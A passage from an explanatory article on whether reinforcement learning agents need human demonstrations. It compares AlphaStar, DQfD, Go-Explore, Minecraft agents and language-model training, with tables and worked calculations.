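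Three of these uses continue long after the agent has found its first reward. Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it will do worse at first because it doesn't yet know how to use them. RL therefore discourages building aircraft, even if they would be better after practice. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions needed to build aircraft and use them well. Human games contain complete examples of such strategies, and the penalty and extra rewards keep the agent trying them.

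This is the opposite of the worry in the maze, where the demonstrator knew only one route and the clone rarely tried another. The 971,000 games cover many strategies, and here RL tended to narrow the agent's choices.

### What each use of human data added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effects of the first three uses in smaller training runs. They report test Elo on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0, the game's Very Easy bot 418 and its Elite bot 603. This scale is separate from the one for Go.

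| Training | Test Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 | |
| Imitation only | 936 | 787 |
| Human start, then RL | 1,020 | 84 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same, plus build-order statistics | 1,540 | 140 |

The agent with no human data was much weaker than the Very Easy bot. An agent that started by imitating humans and then trained with the same kind of RL finished 871 points higher, but 787 of those points came from imitation and only 84 from RL. With the penalty, RL added 464 points to the imitator's rating, and with the build-order statistics it added 604.

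The continuing penalty therefore mattered more than the starting weights for what RL itself could achieve. The starting weights still account for the largest step in the table, and DeepMind did not test the penalty on an agent with random weights, so we can't tell how much the penalty would have done alone. Because the penalty pulls the agent towards the imitator, it might have taught a random network much of the same human play, though more slowly.

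The test opponents probably contributed to the penalty's large effect. They included 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies and early agents from the full league. An agent that had forgotten how to counter some of those strategies would lose points, even if its own favourite strategy had improved. All of the test opponents had also started from human data, which could favour agents familiar with human styles of play. But that bias can hardly explain a score below the Very Easy bot's, since the bot was rated against the same opponents.

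Training length is a more serious limitation. The runs used one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and stopped after 10^10 steps. In the full league, each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, or roughly 1.9 × 10^11 steps. The test ran for about 5% of that number, and an agent trained from scratch might have begun to improve later. The paper also doesn't describe giving the agent without human data anything to replace the human games, such as easier starting positions.

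DeepMind wrote in *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post that accompanied the paper, that an agent without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies. The experiment supports this for DeepMind's method over about two days of training at the league's speed. It doesn't show that every agent trained from scratch would fail, or how good one would become if it eventually began to improve.

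### AlphaStar's final strength

After 44 days of training, DeepMind tested the agents anonymously against people on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The Protoss agent reached a rating of 6,275, the Terran agent 6,048 and the Zerg agent 5,835. On average, the agents placed above 99.8% of ranked players, up from 84% for the agents that only imitated people, so RL had taken them far beyond most of the people whose games they had copied.

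AlphaStar had not passed the best professionals. Vinyals and colleagues calculated a rating of 6,334 for Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who advised the team. By their formula for turning ratings into probabilities, he would win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. In December 2018, a preliminary version had won all ten games of two matches against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. But that version could act more often and didn't have to move a camera around the map, and Wünsch was not playing his usual race.

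AlphaStar's rating is consistent both with the view that human data is necessary and with the view that it limits the learner, because there is no agent trained from scratch for 44 days to compare it with. AlphaStar reached this level with human data, while the agent without it could barely play, which supports the first view. In support of the second, AlphaGo Zero far surpassed human players without human data, whereas AlphaStar, which was penalized throughout training for unhuman play, ended up within the human range.

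AlphaStar might also have stopped where it did for other reasons. DeepMind limited how fast it could act, to well below the peak speeds of human players, and it reacted with a delay. The main agents had improved steadily through the 44 days and might have continued to do so. But human data does seem to have restrained the agent in one way. Its interface let it select groups of units more flexibly than a person can, and Vinyals and colleagues observed that it didn't seem to take advantage of this "because of the human prior". This may have suited them because they wanted a fair contest, but the same restraint could reduce a system's performance where fairness to human opponents doesn't matter.

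### Later agents

No StarCraft II agent since AlphaStar appears to have reached a high level from scratch. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) and *Learning to Play*, a textbook from October 2026, both still treat AlphaStar as the milestone for the game. The strongest successors copied AlphaStar's use of human data.

*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that started from about 105,000 human replays and kept both the KL penalty and the rewards for following human strategies. In June 2020 it beat two professional champions 2–0 each. It played only Terran against Terran on one map, without AlphaStar's camera restriction, and four games are a small sample. Even so, the result is evidence that a human start and a permanent penalty need not hold an agent below professional strength. In one match the agent built many of a unit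 called the Viking and used them to fight on the ground, which people seldom do, and some players then adopted the strategy.

SCC also needed few demonstrations for a good start. With other settings fixed, imitators trained on 4,638 replays and on the full set both peaked at a win rate slightly above 70% against the Elite bot. The full set gave better results only when Wang and colleagues processed more data in each update. On the training map, the imitator won 29 of 100 games against a bot that cheats by seeing the whole map and collecting extra resources. After RL, the final agent won all 100.

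Starting from human play and adding a penalty did not always provide enough variety. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's method with about a thirtieth of its training throughput. In several attempts, their main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks and explored little else. They got a stronger agent by adding more human knowledge, including hand-written rules and exploiters that began as imitators of six specific strategies or units. This agent beat two players from Grandmaster, the top league, 7–0 and 4–1. Demonstrations were more valuable when computation was scarce, which agrees with Patel's view that their benefit fades with scale.

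In a simpler strategy game, Generals.io, starting with easier positions can replace human demonstrations. Two players expand across a grid that is mostly hidden from them, and each tries to capture the other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent from random weights, with a reward only for winning or losing. A random player almost never captures a base at normal distance, so direct training failed. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the bases 2 to 6 cells apart and moved them further apart in stages, each time the agent won at least 60% of games against a random opponent.

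After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier agent that had started from expert replays, but the two agents differed in so many other ways that this is weak evidence about the effect of the replays. The easier starting positions served the same purpose as demonstrations in Patel's argument, because they let an untrained policy win some of the time.

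Generals.io has at most 4,761 possible actions per turn, compared with 10^26 in StarCraft, so the same approach might not work there. In the more complex team game Dota 2, OpenAI's agents reached superhuman strength without demonstrations, but Straka and colleagues note that the agents relied on frequent rewards designed by hand. Those rewards still brought human knowledge of the game into the training.

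### How deep Q-learning from demonstrations works

AlphaStar used nearly a million human games. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) showed how much a learner can get from a handful of games. One person played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game, while the RL runs lasted about 200 million steps.

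Their method, DQfD for short, builds on Q-learning. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. DQfD first makes 750,000 updates on the human data alone, then starts to play. In both phases, for the demonstrations, it reduces the sum

J = J_1 + J_10 + J_margin + 0.00001 × J_weights

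The first term compares the estimate with what happened one step later:

J_1 = (r + 0.99 × Q_old(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the action the network currently rates highest there. Q_old is a slightly older copy of the network, which keeps the target stable. J_10 applies the same calculation over ten steps, so that a reward affects the values of earlier actions sooner. J_weights penalises large weights to stop the network from overfitting to the small set of demonstrations.

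The remaining term makes the network imitate the player:

J_margin = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_human)

The margin m(a) is 0 for the action the person took and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose the person jumped, and the network's estimated values are 2.0 for jumping, 1.5 for moving left and 1.0 for standing still. With the margin added, moving left has the largest total, 2.3, so the loss is 2.3 minus 2.0, or 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the value of jumping is at least 0.8 higher than the value of every other action.

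The recordings contain no evidence about actions the person never took, so without this term the network's values for those actions would be arbitrary, and some would be too high. Q-learning builds its targets from the highest value in the next situation, so pre-training would spread these errors to earlier situations. The margin keeps the values of untried actions below that of the demonstrated one until the agent can test them.

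Once DQfD starts to play, it also trains on its own experience. When its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest of that experience but never the demonstrations. Like AlphaStar's penalty, the margin term applies throughout training, but it is used only on the human data, so it directly affects only situations the demonstrator encountered.

### Results on 42 Atari games

Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with a strong Q-learning agent that learned from scratch, with the same network design and one-step and ten-step learning. This comes close to the two-starts test, although the baseline also lacked DQfD's penalty on large weights.

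DQfD scored higher than the agent trained from scratch over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and that agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. The delay matters little in a simulator, but Hester and colleagues had in mind systems like data centres and vehicles, where an agent may never get so many attempts and its early mistakes have real consequences. DQfD also learned to beat its best demonstration in 14 games, so the person's score was not a fixed limit.

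The later results are more evenly divided. The paper gives each agent's best average score over any 3 million steps, and on that measure the agent from scratch was ahead in 22 games and DQfD in 20. In 11 of the 42 the two scores were within 5% of each other. In others the gap was large in one direction or the other, as these six games show:

| Game | Best human demonstration | DQfD | RL from scratch |
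|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 12,362 | 1,863 |
| Pong | 0 | 10.7 | 16.7 |
| Gopher | 22,520 | 7,810 | 12,003 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 |

In Private Eye, as in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained from scratch found almost no reward. DQfD did no better in Private Eye than pure imitation, which scored 43,048, so nearly all of its success came from the human data. In Hero, by contrast, the demonstrations gave the agent a starting point, and RL then raised its score above the human demonstrator's.

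In Video Pinball, the demonstrations seem to have capped DQfD's score. The agent trained from scratch scored three times as much as the best demonstration, while DQfD scored below that demonstration. A weak demonstrator could explain this result, but in Gopher the demonstrator outscored both agents and DQfD still did worse than the agent trained from scratch. Hester and colleagues suggest that people may play very differently from how an agent would learn to play, and may use information the agent doesn't have. DQfD's added penalty on large weights could also have contributed, so the experiment doesn't prove that the demonstrations caused the shortfall.

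On two games, the team also tried simpler ways of using the same demonstrations. One put them in the memory at the start and let new experience overwrite them, and another kept them but had no imitation term. Both did worse than DQfD. In the hardest games, DQfD drew on the demonstrations more often as training went on, because the agent kept reaching new parts of the game where they were useful again. As with AlphaStar, much of the benefit came from continuing to use the human data during RL.

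## Whether the learner can find reward without being shown

The two sides disagree first about whether a learner can find reward by itself. Supporters of starting from human demonstrations argue that when a task is long and gives reward only at the end, trial and error will practically never succeed. This is true of the simplest kind of exploration, in which the learner makes random attempts from the beginning every time. But agents that had seen no human play later succeeded at two video-game tasks that once seemed to need human examples, Montezuma's Revenge and finding diamonds in Minecraft, although the Minecraft agent had easier controls. Better exploration, more informative rewards and easier starting positions can each replace a demonstration.

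### How much one demonstration saves

Suppose a task has H steps with A choices at each, and the learner earns a reward only if it makes the right choice every time. A random attempt succeeds with probability 1/A^H, so the learner needs about A^H attempts to succeed once.

With one demonstration in a simulator, the learner can start at successively earlier points in the demonstration, as in the maze example. If it remembers what it has learned, each new starting point adds only one unknown choice, which takes about A attempts to find, so the whole task takes about A × H attempts.

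| Choices per step (A) | Steps (H) | Random attempts (A^H) | Attempts using one demonstration (A × H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 729 | 18 |
| 3 | 20 | 3.5 billion | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 120 |

The first two rows are the mazes described earlier, and the third has a counterpart in Minecraft. A neural network usually has to see a success many times before it learns from it, so real totals are much higher in both columns. The first column still grows far faster than the second.

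Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, measured this growth on a toy task in which one action moves the agent along a cliff and the other makes it fall off. When every attempt started at the beginning, training time grew exponentially with the length of the cliff. When the starting point moved backwards along a demonstration, training time grew with the square of the length. (They counted steps instead of attempts, and attempts get longer as the starting point moves back.)

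One example can also be enough when the learner imitates it. Khan and colleagues trained a Lunar Lander agent that first copied a single successful landing by their pretrained model. The agent then reached a score of 200 after 216,000 steps of RL, while an agent trained from scratch did not reach that score in a million steps.

Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general result that doesn't require a simulator with adjustable starting points. An existing policy, called the guide, plays the first part of each attempt and the learner plays the rest, taking over earlier as it improves. After T samples, the learner's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

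C × H^(5/2) × S^(1/2) × A / T^(1/2)

where S is the number of possible situations. If H doubles and nothing else changes, the learner needs 32 times as many samples to guarantee the same result. For a random learner, going from 20 junctions to 40 raises the expected number of attempts from 3.5 billion to about 10^19.

C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy reaches a situation and how often the guide does, so it is low when the guide covers the situations that the best policy reaches. The guide may choose badly in those situations, since the learner will find better actions. But if the guide never reaches a situation that the best policy passes through, C is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. In the six-junction maze, a guide that takes only the long route never reaches the last five junctions of the short one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will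 find the short route.

Uchendu and colleagues contrast their result with a 1993 theorem, which shows that for some tasks, a learner that explores only by occasionally acting at random needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with H. They point out that methods that favour actions with uncertain values, which the theorem doesn't cover, can avoid exponential growth without a guide. But these methods need good estimates of that uncertainty, which are hard to get from a neural network whose only input is images.

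The twenty-junction maze shows why this is possible. If a learner wrote down every dead end and always returned to the furthest junction it had reached, it would make at most two wrong turns at each junction and reach the exit within 41 attempts, without a demonstration. The 3.5 billion attempts result from starting again at random every time and ignoring partial progress.

### Why random play is enough to start in Go

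A 200-move game of Go with 300 choices per move can unfold in about 10^495 ways, yet a random player beats another random player half the time. This is because the players compare territory at the end, so every finished game has a winner, however badly both sides played. The A^H calculation applies only when one or very few sequences earn the reward.

Self-play matters as much as the scoring. A random player would lose every game against a professional, and it can't learn which moves were better if the reward never varies. Against a copy of itself, a player wins about half of its games however strong it becomes, so AlphaGo Zero could learn throughout training.

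Self-play in StarCraft II also gives the learner an equally skilled opponent, but two random players may never finish a game, and a random player loses to the built-in bot. Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent avoided a similar problem because its first games started with the two bases close together.

Montezuma's Revenge and the Minecraft diamond task have no opponent that could be made as weak as the agent, so the agent has to get past the obstacles as they are to reach its first reward.

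### Montezuma's Revenge

In this Atari game, the player explores a series of rooms full of traps. To reach the key that gives the first reward, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. According to Salimans and Chen, random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites an early deep Q-learning agent's score of 0 after 200 million frames.

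Researchers first tried two remedies. One was a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations the agent has rarely seen. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* reports a peak score of 6,600 for both its own agent and one from 2016, neither of which used human play. The other remedy was to learn from demonstrations. Salimans and Chen list a score of 4,740 for DQfD and much higher scores for two later agents: 29,384 for an extended version of DQfD and 41,098 for an agent that learned from YouTube videos. Different groups evaluated their agents differently, so small gaps mean little, but novelty bonuses had already reached about the same level as the first version of DQfD.

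Salimans and Chen then used the backward method on a single recorded game. They were novices at Montezuma's Revenge, but scored 71,500 using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The agent began near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts scored as well as the recording did from that point on, the starting point moved earlier in the recording. The agent received reward only for points in the game, not for copying the recorded actions.

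The agent finished with 74,500 points. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrators and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature of the game they hadn't known about. It learned where to find reward from the demonstration but wasn't limited to the recorded score. However, Salimans and Chen could not get the method to work on the games Gravitar and Pitfall. The agent was also fragile, and its average score fell to 10,000 under "sticky actions", a standard test in which the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time.

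Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) introduced in *First return, then explore*, needs no human play. It works much like the maze learner that writes down its dead ends:

- It keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best sequence of actions that led to each. It shrinks the game's images to coarse grey ones, so that similar images count as the same place.
- It picks a place from the archive, favouring those from which it has explored less, and restores the simulator to that exact point.
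- It takes 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that it keeps moving in one direction.
- It adds any new places to the archive, and replaces an old route when it finds a better one.

If a jump near the key fails, Go-Explore can try again from just before the jump, without climbing down the first ladder again. Ecoffet and colleagues ran this search ten times and took the best sequence from each run. They then trained a network with a modified version of Salimans and Chen's backward method, using these ten program-generated sequences as the demonstrations.

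The following table shows how the scores and budgets changed. Ecoffet and colleagues put the average human score at 4,753.

| Agent | Human play | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deep Q-learning | none | 200 million frames | 0 |
| DQfD | a few recorded games | about 200 million steps | 4,740 |
| Backward method | one recorded game | 50 billion frames | 74,500 (10,000 with sticky actions) |
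| Go-Explore | none | about 30 billion frames | 43,791 with sticky actions |
| Go-Explore with game-specific features | none | about 20 billion frames | 1,731,645 with sticky actions |

With sticky actions, Go-Explore scored over four times as much as the agent that started from a human game. Part of the difference arises because Ecoffet and colleagues added this kind of noise while training the network. In Private Eye, Go-Explore averaged 95,756, more than twice DQfD's score and well above the best human demonstration DQfD learned from. It also did well on Pitfall, one of the games on which the backward method had failed.

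Both Go-Explore agents in the table relied on a simulator that can save and restore its state, which isn't possible in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that has to play its way back to each place. It scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, so restoring the simulator helped greatly but wasn't essential. That version and the record-breaking one used a description of the game that people had chosen: the room, the character's position, the level and the keys the character held. With this information, Go-Explore scored about 40 times higher and passed the human record of 1.2 million. The description specified which differences between situations mattered, but not what to do in any of them.

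### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player must first collect wood, make tools from it, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron in a furnace and dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained agents that used a mouse and keyboard as people do, with 20 actions per second. To collect a single log, the agent must hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. If it chooses at random whether to press the button at each step, with even odds, it will succeed about once in 10^18 attempts, even when it starts out facing a tree.

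OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft while it recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. It used about 2,000 hours of this play to train a network that infers a player's actions from video. That network then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and OpenAI trained a policy to imitate the labelled play.

OpenAI then trained the agents with RL for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, rewarding them for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. The one that started from the imitation policy got as far as iron ore and furnaces but didn't learn to smelt iron. For a third agent, OpenAI first trained the imitation policy further on a subset of the same videos, chosen to show the opening minutes of the game. After RL, this agent found diamonds in almost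 20% of episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal and time limit found diamonds 15% of the time and made the pickaxe 12% of the time.

The random agent failed even though it could earn a reward for every item, since intermediate rewards don't help a learner that can't reach the first one.

These agents also needed continuing help from the human data, as AlphaStar had. Baker and colleagues added a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. Without it, the third agent stalled after 100,000 episodes and never got beyond crafting tables. The agent can lose a skill like smelting while it is still learning to chop wood, because smelting earns nothing until the agent has both ore and a furnace.

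DreamerV3 later found diamonds without human data (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). The agent learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises inside its own predictions, so it learns more from each step in the real game. It received rewards for 12 items, ending with the diamond. Hafner and colleagues trained it ten times, and each time it found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time. Each run took nine days on one GPU, whereas OpenAI had needed 720 GPUs for nine days just to train its main imitation policy.

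But DreamerV3 had an easier version of the task. It could craft an item with a single action instead of dragging materials around a menu, and blocks broke much faster. Hafner and colleagues sped up block breaking because a policy that chooses its actions at random could hardly ever hold a button down for hundreds of steps. With these changes, several standard RL algorithms got as far as an iron pickaxe from scratch, whereas OpenAI's agent from scratch had struggled to collect wood. The changes therefore probably removed much of the exploration problem, and DreamerV3's learning method made the difference at the last and hardest stage. We can't tell from these results which project produced the better player, because finding one diamond during a training run is much easier than finding diamonds in 20% of episodes.

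A later agent, Dreamer 4, by contrast, learned only from recorded human play. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a model of the game on 2,541 hours of OpenAI's recordings, then ran RL inside that model. The agent never practised in Minecraft itself. In tests with the full mouse and keyboard controls, it found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes and made an iron pickaxe in 29%, compared with 11% for an imitation policy built on a large pretrained model. The researchers were interested in tasks such as robotics, where practice by a half-trained agent can be slow and dangerous. For such tasks, the recordings replace practice in the real environment as well as showing the agent where the reward is.

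Baker and colleagues described their hardest tasks as "impossible to learn from scratch" with RL. That fits their results with the algorithm, controls and rewards they used, and neither Dreamer agent contradicts it, since one had easier controls and the other used human data. But such judgments can go out of date quickly. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent without demonstrations scored nothing in 2015, and another passed the human record five years later. When an agent fails from scratch, it needs some kind of help, but human play may be only one of several kinds that would work. The same caution applies to DeepMind's statement that an agent without prior knowledge had almost no chance in StarCraft II.

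Methods that find reward without demonstrations can need a great deal of experience. Go-Explore used tens of billions of frames, and DreamerV3 needed 100 days of game time to find what an experienced player can find in 20 minutes. A fast simulator can supply that much experience. But when each attempt takes a day or costs money, one demonstration that saves a thousand attempts may still be the only practical choice.

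### Rewards and starting positions designed by people

OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, OpenAI Five, reached world-champion level by learning from frequent hand-designed rewards instead of human games. Such rewards can reduce exploration as much as a demonstration does. In the twenty-junction maze, a small reward for each correct turn would let the learner solve the maze one junction at a time, in about 60 attempts.

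But whoever sets those rewards must already know which turns are correct. If the designer knows only the long route, the rewards will lead the learner away from the short one, just as demonstrations of the long route would. Ecoffet and colleagues also give the example of a robot that has to reach a coffee machine. A reward for getting closer could lead the robot into a dead end, or the robot could earn the reward in an unwanted way, such as by knocking over furniture.

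Recent work in robotics needs less knowledge from the designer. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as picking up a table leg and screwing it into place. A person specifies the object, the goal and the work area, and a program generates many starting positions. The arm may start out reaching for the object, touching it, holding it in the air or about to finish the task. Some attempts therefore begin close to success, as in the backward method, but nobody has to demonstrate a route. Every task uses the same reward, which is given mainly for finishing, with general terms for moving the object towards the goal and keeping the gripper near the object.

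The robots found their own ways of doing the tasks. In one task, an arm that had to put a drawer into a cabinet learned to flip the drawer over and push it in without ever gripping it firmly. Yin and colleagues expect that demonstrations could still speed up training where available.

### KlaskTron-IL: varying the start and the reward

If informative rewards can replace demonstrations, starting from human demonstrations should matter less as the reward becomes more detailed. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) tests this directly, on a small scale, in the table game Klask. Each player moves a peg with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the other player's goal. A player can also lose by letting the peg fall into their own goal.

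Sohm and colleagues trained agents in a simulator of the game, starting from either random weights or an imitation policy and using either a sparse or a dense reward. The sparse reward was +10 for scoring a goal and −10 for conceding one. The dense reward added a penalty of 10 when the agent's peg fell into its own goal, and smaller terms for things such as hitting the ball and moving it towards the opponent's goal. They trained each of the four combinations five times with different random seeds, and each resulting agent played 1,000 episodes against the same fixed opponent. An episode lasted at most 250 steps.

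| Reward | Start | Episodes ending with the peg in the agent's own goal | Average length in steps | Goals scored per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | random | 34% | 97.9 | 0.123 |
| Sparse | imitation | 13% | 136.3 | 0.138 |
| Dense | random | 5.1% | 153.2 | 0.130 |
| Dense | imitation | 6.7% | 149.9 | 0.128 |

With the sparse reward, starting from imitation made training steadier. Two of the five agents that started from random weights lost their peg in about half of their episodes, while none of the five that started from imitation lost it in more than 24%. Because the agents with random starts varied so much, only the effect of imitation on episode length was statistically clear (an increase of 38.4 steps, 95% interval 2.2 to 74.5). With the dense reward, starting from imitation had no detectable effect on any of the three measures.

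Imitation helped most in keeping agents out of their own goal, a mistake that the dense reward penalises and the sparse reward does not. The penalty worked better than imitation, since agents with a dense reward and a random start lost their pegs less often than agents with a sparse reward and an imitation start.

Sohm and colleagues don't say which demonstrations they used for the imitation start in this experiment. The project's dataset contains 27 minutes of play by people at a laboratory tournament and a much larger set of games played by an RL agent. If they used the agent's games, the "imitation" runs had indirect access to a detailed reward, because that agent had trained with extra rewards for staying near the ball and moving it towards the goal.

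Klask is also a much easier exploration problem than Montezuma's Revenge, since agents that started from random weights with the sparse reward scored about one goal in every eight episodes. The experiment therefore tests whether imitation steadies a learner that can already find some reward. With five runs per combination, it could also have missed a modest effect under the dense reward. An earlier comparison, with one run of each kind, had suggested that the imitation start made agents with the dense reward worse, but that apparent harm disappeared when Sohm and colleagues added more runs and changed the opponent.

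## Whether a human start still limits a learner after long training

Even a learner that needed human help to find its first reward could end up weaker because of that help. Supporters of learning from scratch expect human habits to persist through training, while supporters of a human start expect trial and error to correct them. Both can happen, depending mainly on whether training keeps pulling the policy back towards human behaviour and whether the learner ever tries the better action. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, where imitation before RL raised final results in some experiments and lowered them in others. But all these models had first learned from human text, so the experiments can't show what a learner without any human data would have achieved.

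### The effect of a permanent penalty

AlphaStar paid a KL penalty for departing from human play throughout its training. For a penalty of this kind, we can calculate where training leads. Take a single decision in which action a earns reward r(a), and suppose the learner maximises its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the human policy. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so r(a) − β log [π(a) / π_human(a)] must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

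π(a) = π_human(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people take an unconventional action once in 1,000 times, and it earns 1 more than any other action. If β is the weight of the penalty for departing from human behavior, the best policy under that penalty multiplies the action's odds by exp(1/β). With β at 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, and the policy takes the action only 0.7% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the policy takes it 96% of the time. Longer training won't change either figure, because each describes the policy that training is approaching.

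The rarer an action is among people, the weaker the penalty has to be for the learner to take it often. If people take it once in a million times, a learner with a β of 0.1 takes it about 2% of the time. The penalty also adds up over a sequence of decisions. A plan of ten choices, each with a human probability of 0.1, has a probability of one in ten billion under the human policy, even though no single step is very unusual.

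*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same trade-off by varying the weight on imitating an expert policy in simulated control tasks. With a weight of 1, the learner stayed near the expert's score on a task of spinning an object with a finger. On three tasks with a humanoid body, the learner scored almost nothing with a weight of 0 or 0.01, and a weight of 1 gave lower final scores than a moderate weight. The weight made little difference on two other tasks.

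Engineers can keep the stabilising effect of a penalty without permanently tying the learner to its human start, for example by periodically replacing the reference policy with the learner's latest policy. The learner still changes slowly, but it can gradually move far from the people it first copied. If training converges before each replacement, the exponential factor applies again in every round. In the example with β at 0.5, the unconventional action's share rises from 0.7% after the first round to 5%, 29%, 75% and then 96% after the fifth.

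### Actions the learner never tries

Removing the penalty doesn't guarantee the learner will find the better action, because RL can't reinforce an action the policy has never taken. If the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of taking an action on each try, it has about a 90% chance of never taking it in 100,000 tries. It would need about 3 million tries for a 95% chance of taking it at least once.

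Those figures hold only if the probability stays fixed, but RL usually changes it. As the learner becomes more confident in a conventional action that works, it takes the alternatives less often. Suppose the unconventional action starts at one in a million and its probability halves after every 1,000 tries. The expected number of times the learner takes it is then 0.002, so the chance of it ever doing so is only about 0.2%, however long training continues. A learner can therefore settle permanently on a human habit even without a penalty for departing from it.

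The usual way to keep a human start from limiting a learner is to force exploration, as with the random noise in AlphaGo Master's training. Other methods reward the policy for varying its choices or restart training from different situations.

Starting from scratch has an advantage here only if it makes the better action more likely than a human start does, which depends on the number of possible actions. In Go, a random policy gives each of 362 moves a probability of about 0.3%. If human players choose a good move only once in 10,000 times, random play will try it far more often than a policy trained to imitate them. But a language model that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write any particular ten-token sentence only once in 10^50 attempts. A model trained on human text might express an unusual idea once in a million attempts, which is still vastly more often.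 Human data can therefore make a system favor other human ideas over an unusual one, yet still make the unusual idea much easier to reach than it would be from random weights.

### Less variety and less adaptable networks

Imitation can reduce the variety of a policy's behaviour even if the demonstrations are correct. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) studied a card game in which a model must combine four numbers to make 24. For the cards 1, 1, 4 and 6, both 4 × 6 × 1 × 1 and 4 × 6 + 1 − 1 are correct. If the training example contains only the first formula, imitation makes the second less likely, while RL that rewards reaching 24 rewards both.

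This matters for later RL because the usual algorithm for language models learns from differences between answers. The algorithm is called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It samples a group of answers to one question and gives each answer the score

(reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, it gets a score of about 3.9 and the others get about −0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that narrow imitation makes such groups more common. A model that can use several methods has more chances to solve a hard question than one that repeats the same failing method 16 times.

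Liu and colleagues tested this by adding variety to the demonstrations. They had a program rewrite existing solutions to maths and logic problems using rules that preserve correctness, such as changing a(b + c) to ab + ac. Across models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), this gave the highest accuracy after RL. Rewording a solution without changing its steps helped less. The demonstrations in every version came from the same problems, so the result suggests that a narrow range of methods limits RL more than imitation itself does.

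Previous training may also make the network itself less adaptable. Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on part of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks did worse on new images than networks trained on the full dataset from random weights, although both fitted the training images equally well. Shrinking the weights and adding noise between the two stages removed most of the difference.

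These experiments involved no RL and no human demonstrations of actions, so they only suggest how a human start might do harm. A self-taught learner could have the same problem. AlphaGo Zero, for example, also trained on weak games before strong ones, though it played the weak games itself.

### What language models have already learned from people

A language model can learn from people at two stages before RL. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from a vast collection that includes textbooks, programs, arguments and mistakes. Developers may then train it to imitate worked solutions to the kind of task that RL will use, a stage they often call a cold start. This stage typically uses thousands of examples, a tiny amount of data compared with pre-training.

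Pre-training exposes the model to many people's methods, including rare ones, so the model gives some probability to a wide range of approaches. Task demonstrations train it to favor some of these approaches over others. They can make success much more frequent, but they can also concentrate the model on one style of solution.

Experiments that skip the cold start test only the effect of task demonstrations, because the language model has still been pre-trained on human text. AlphaGo Zero began with neither kind of human data, so a language model that goes straight from pre-training to RL is only partly comparable to it.

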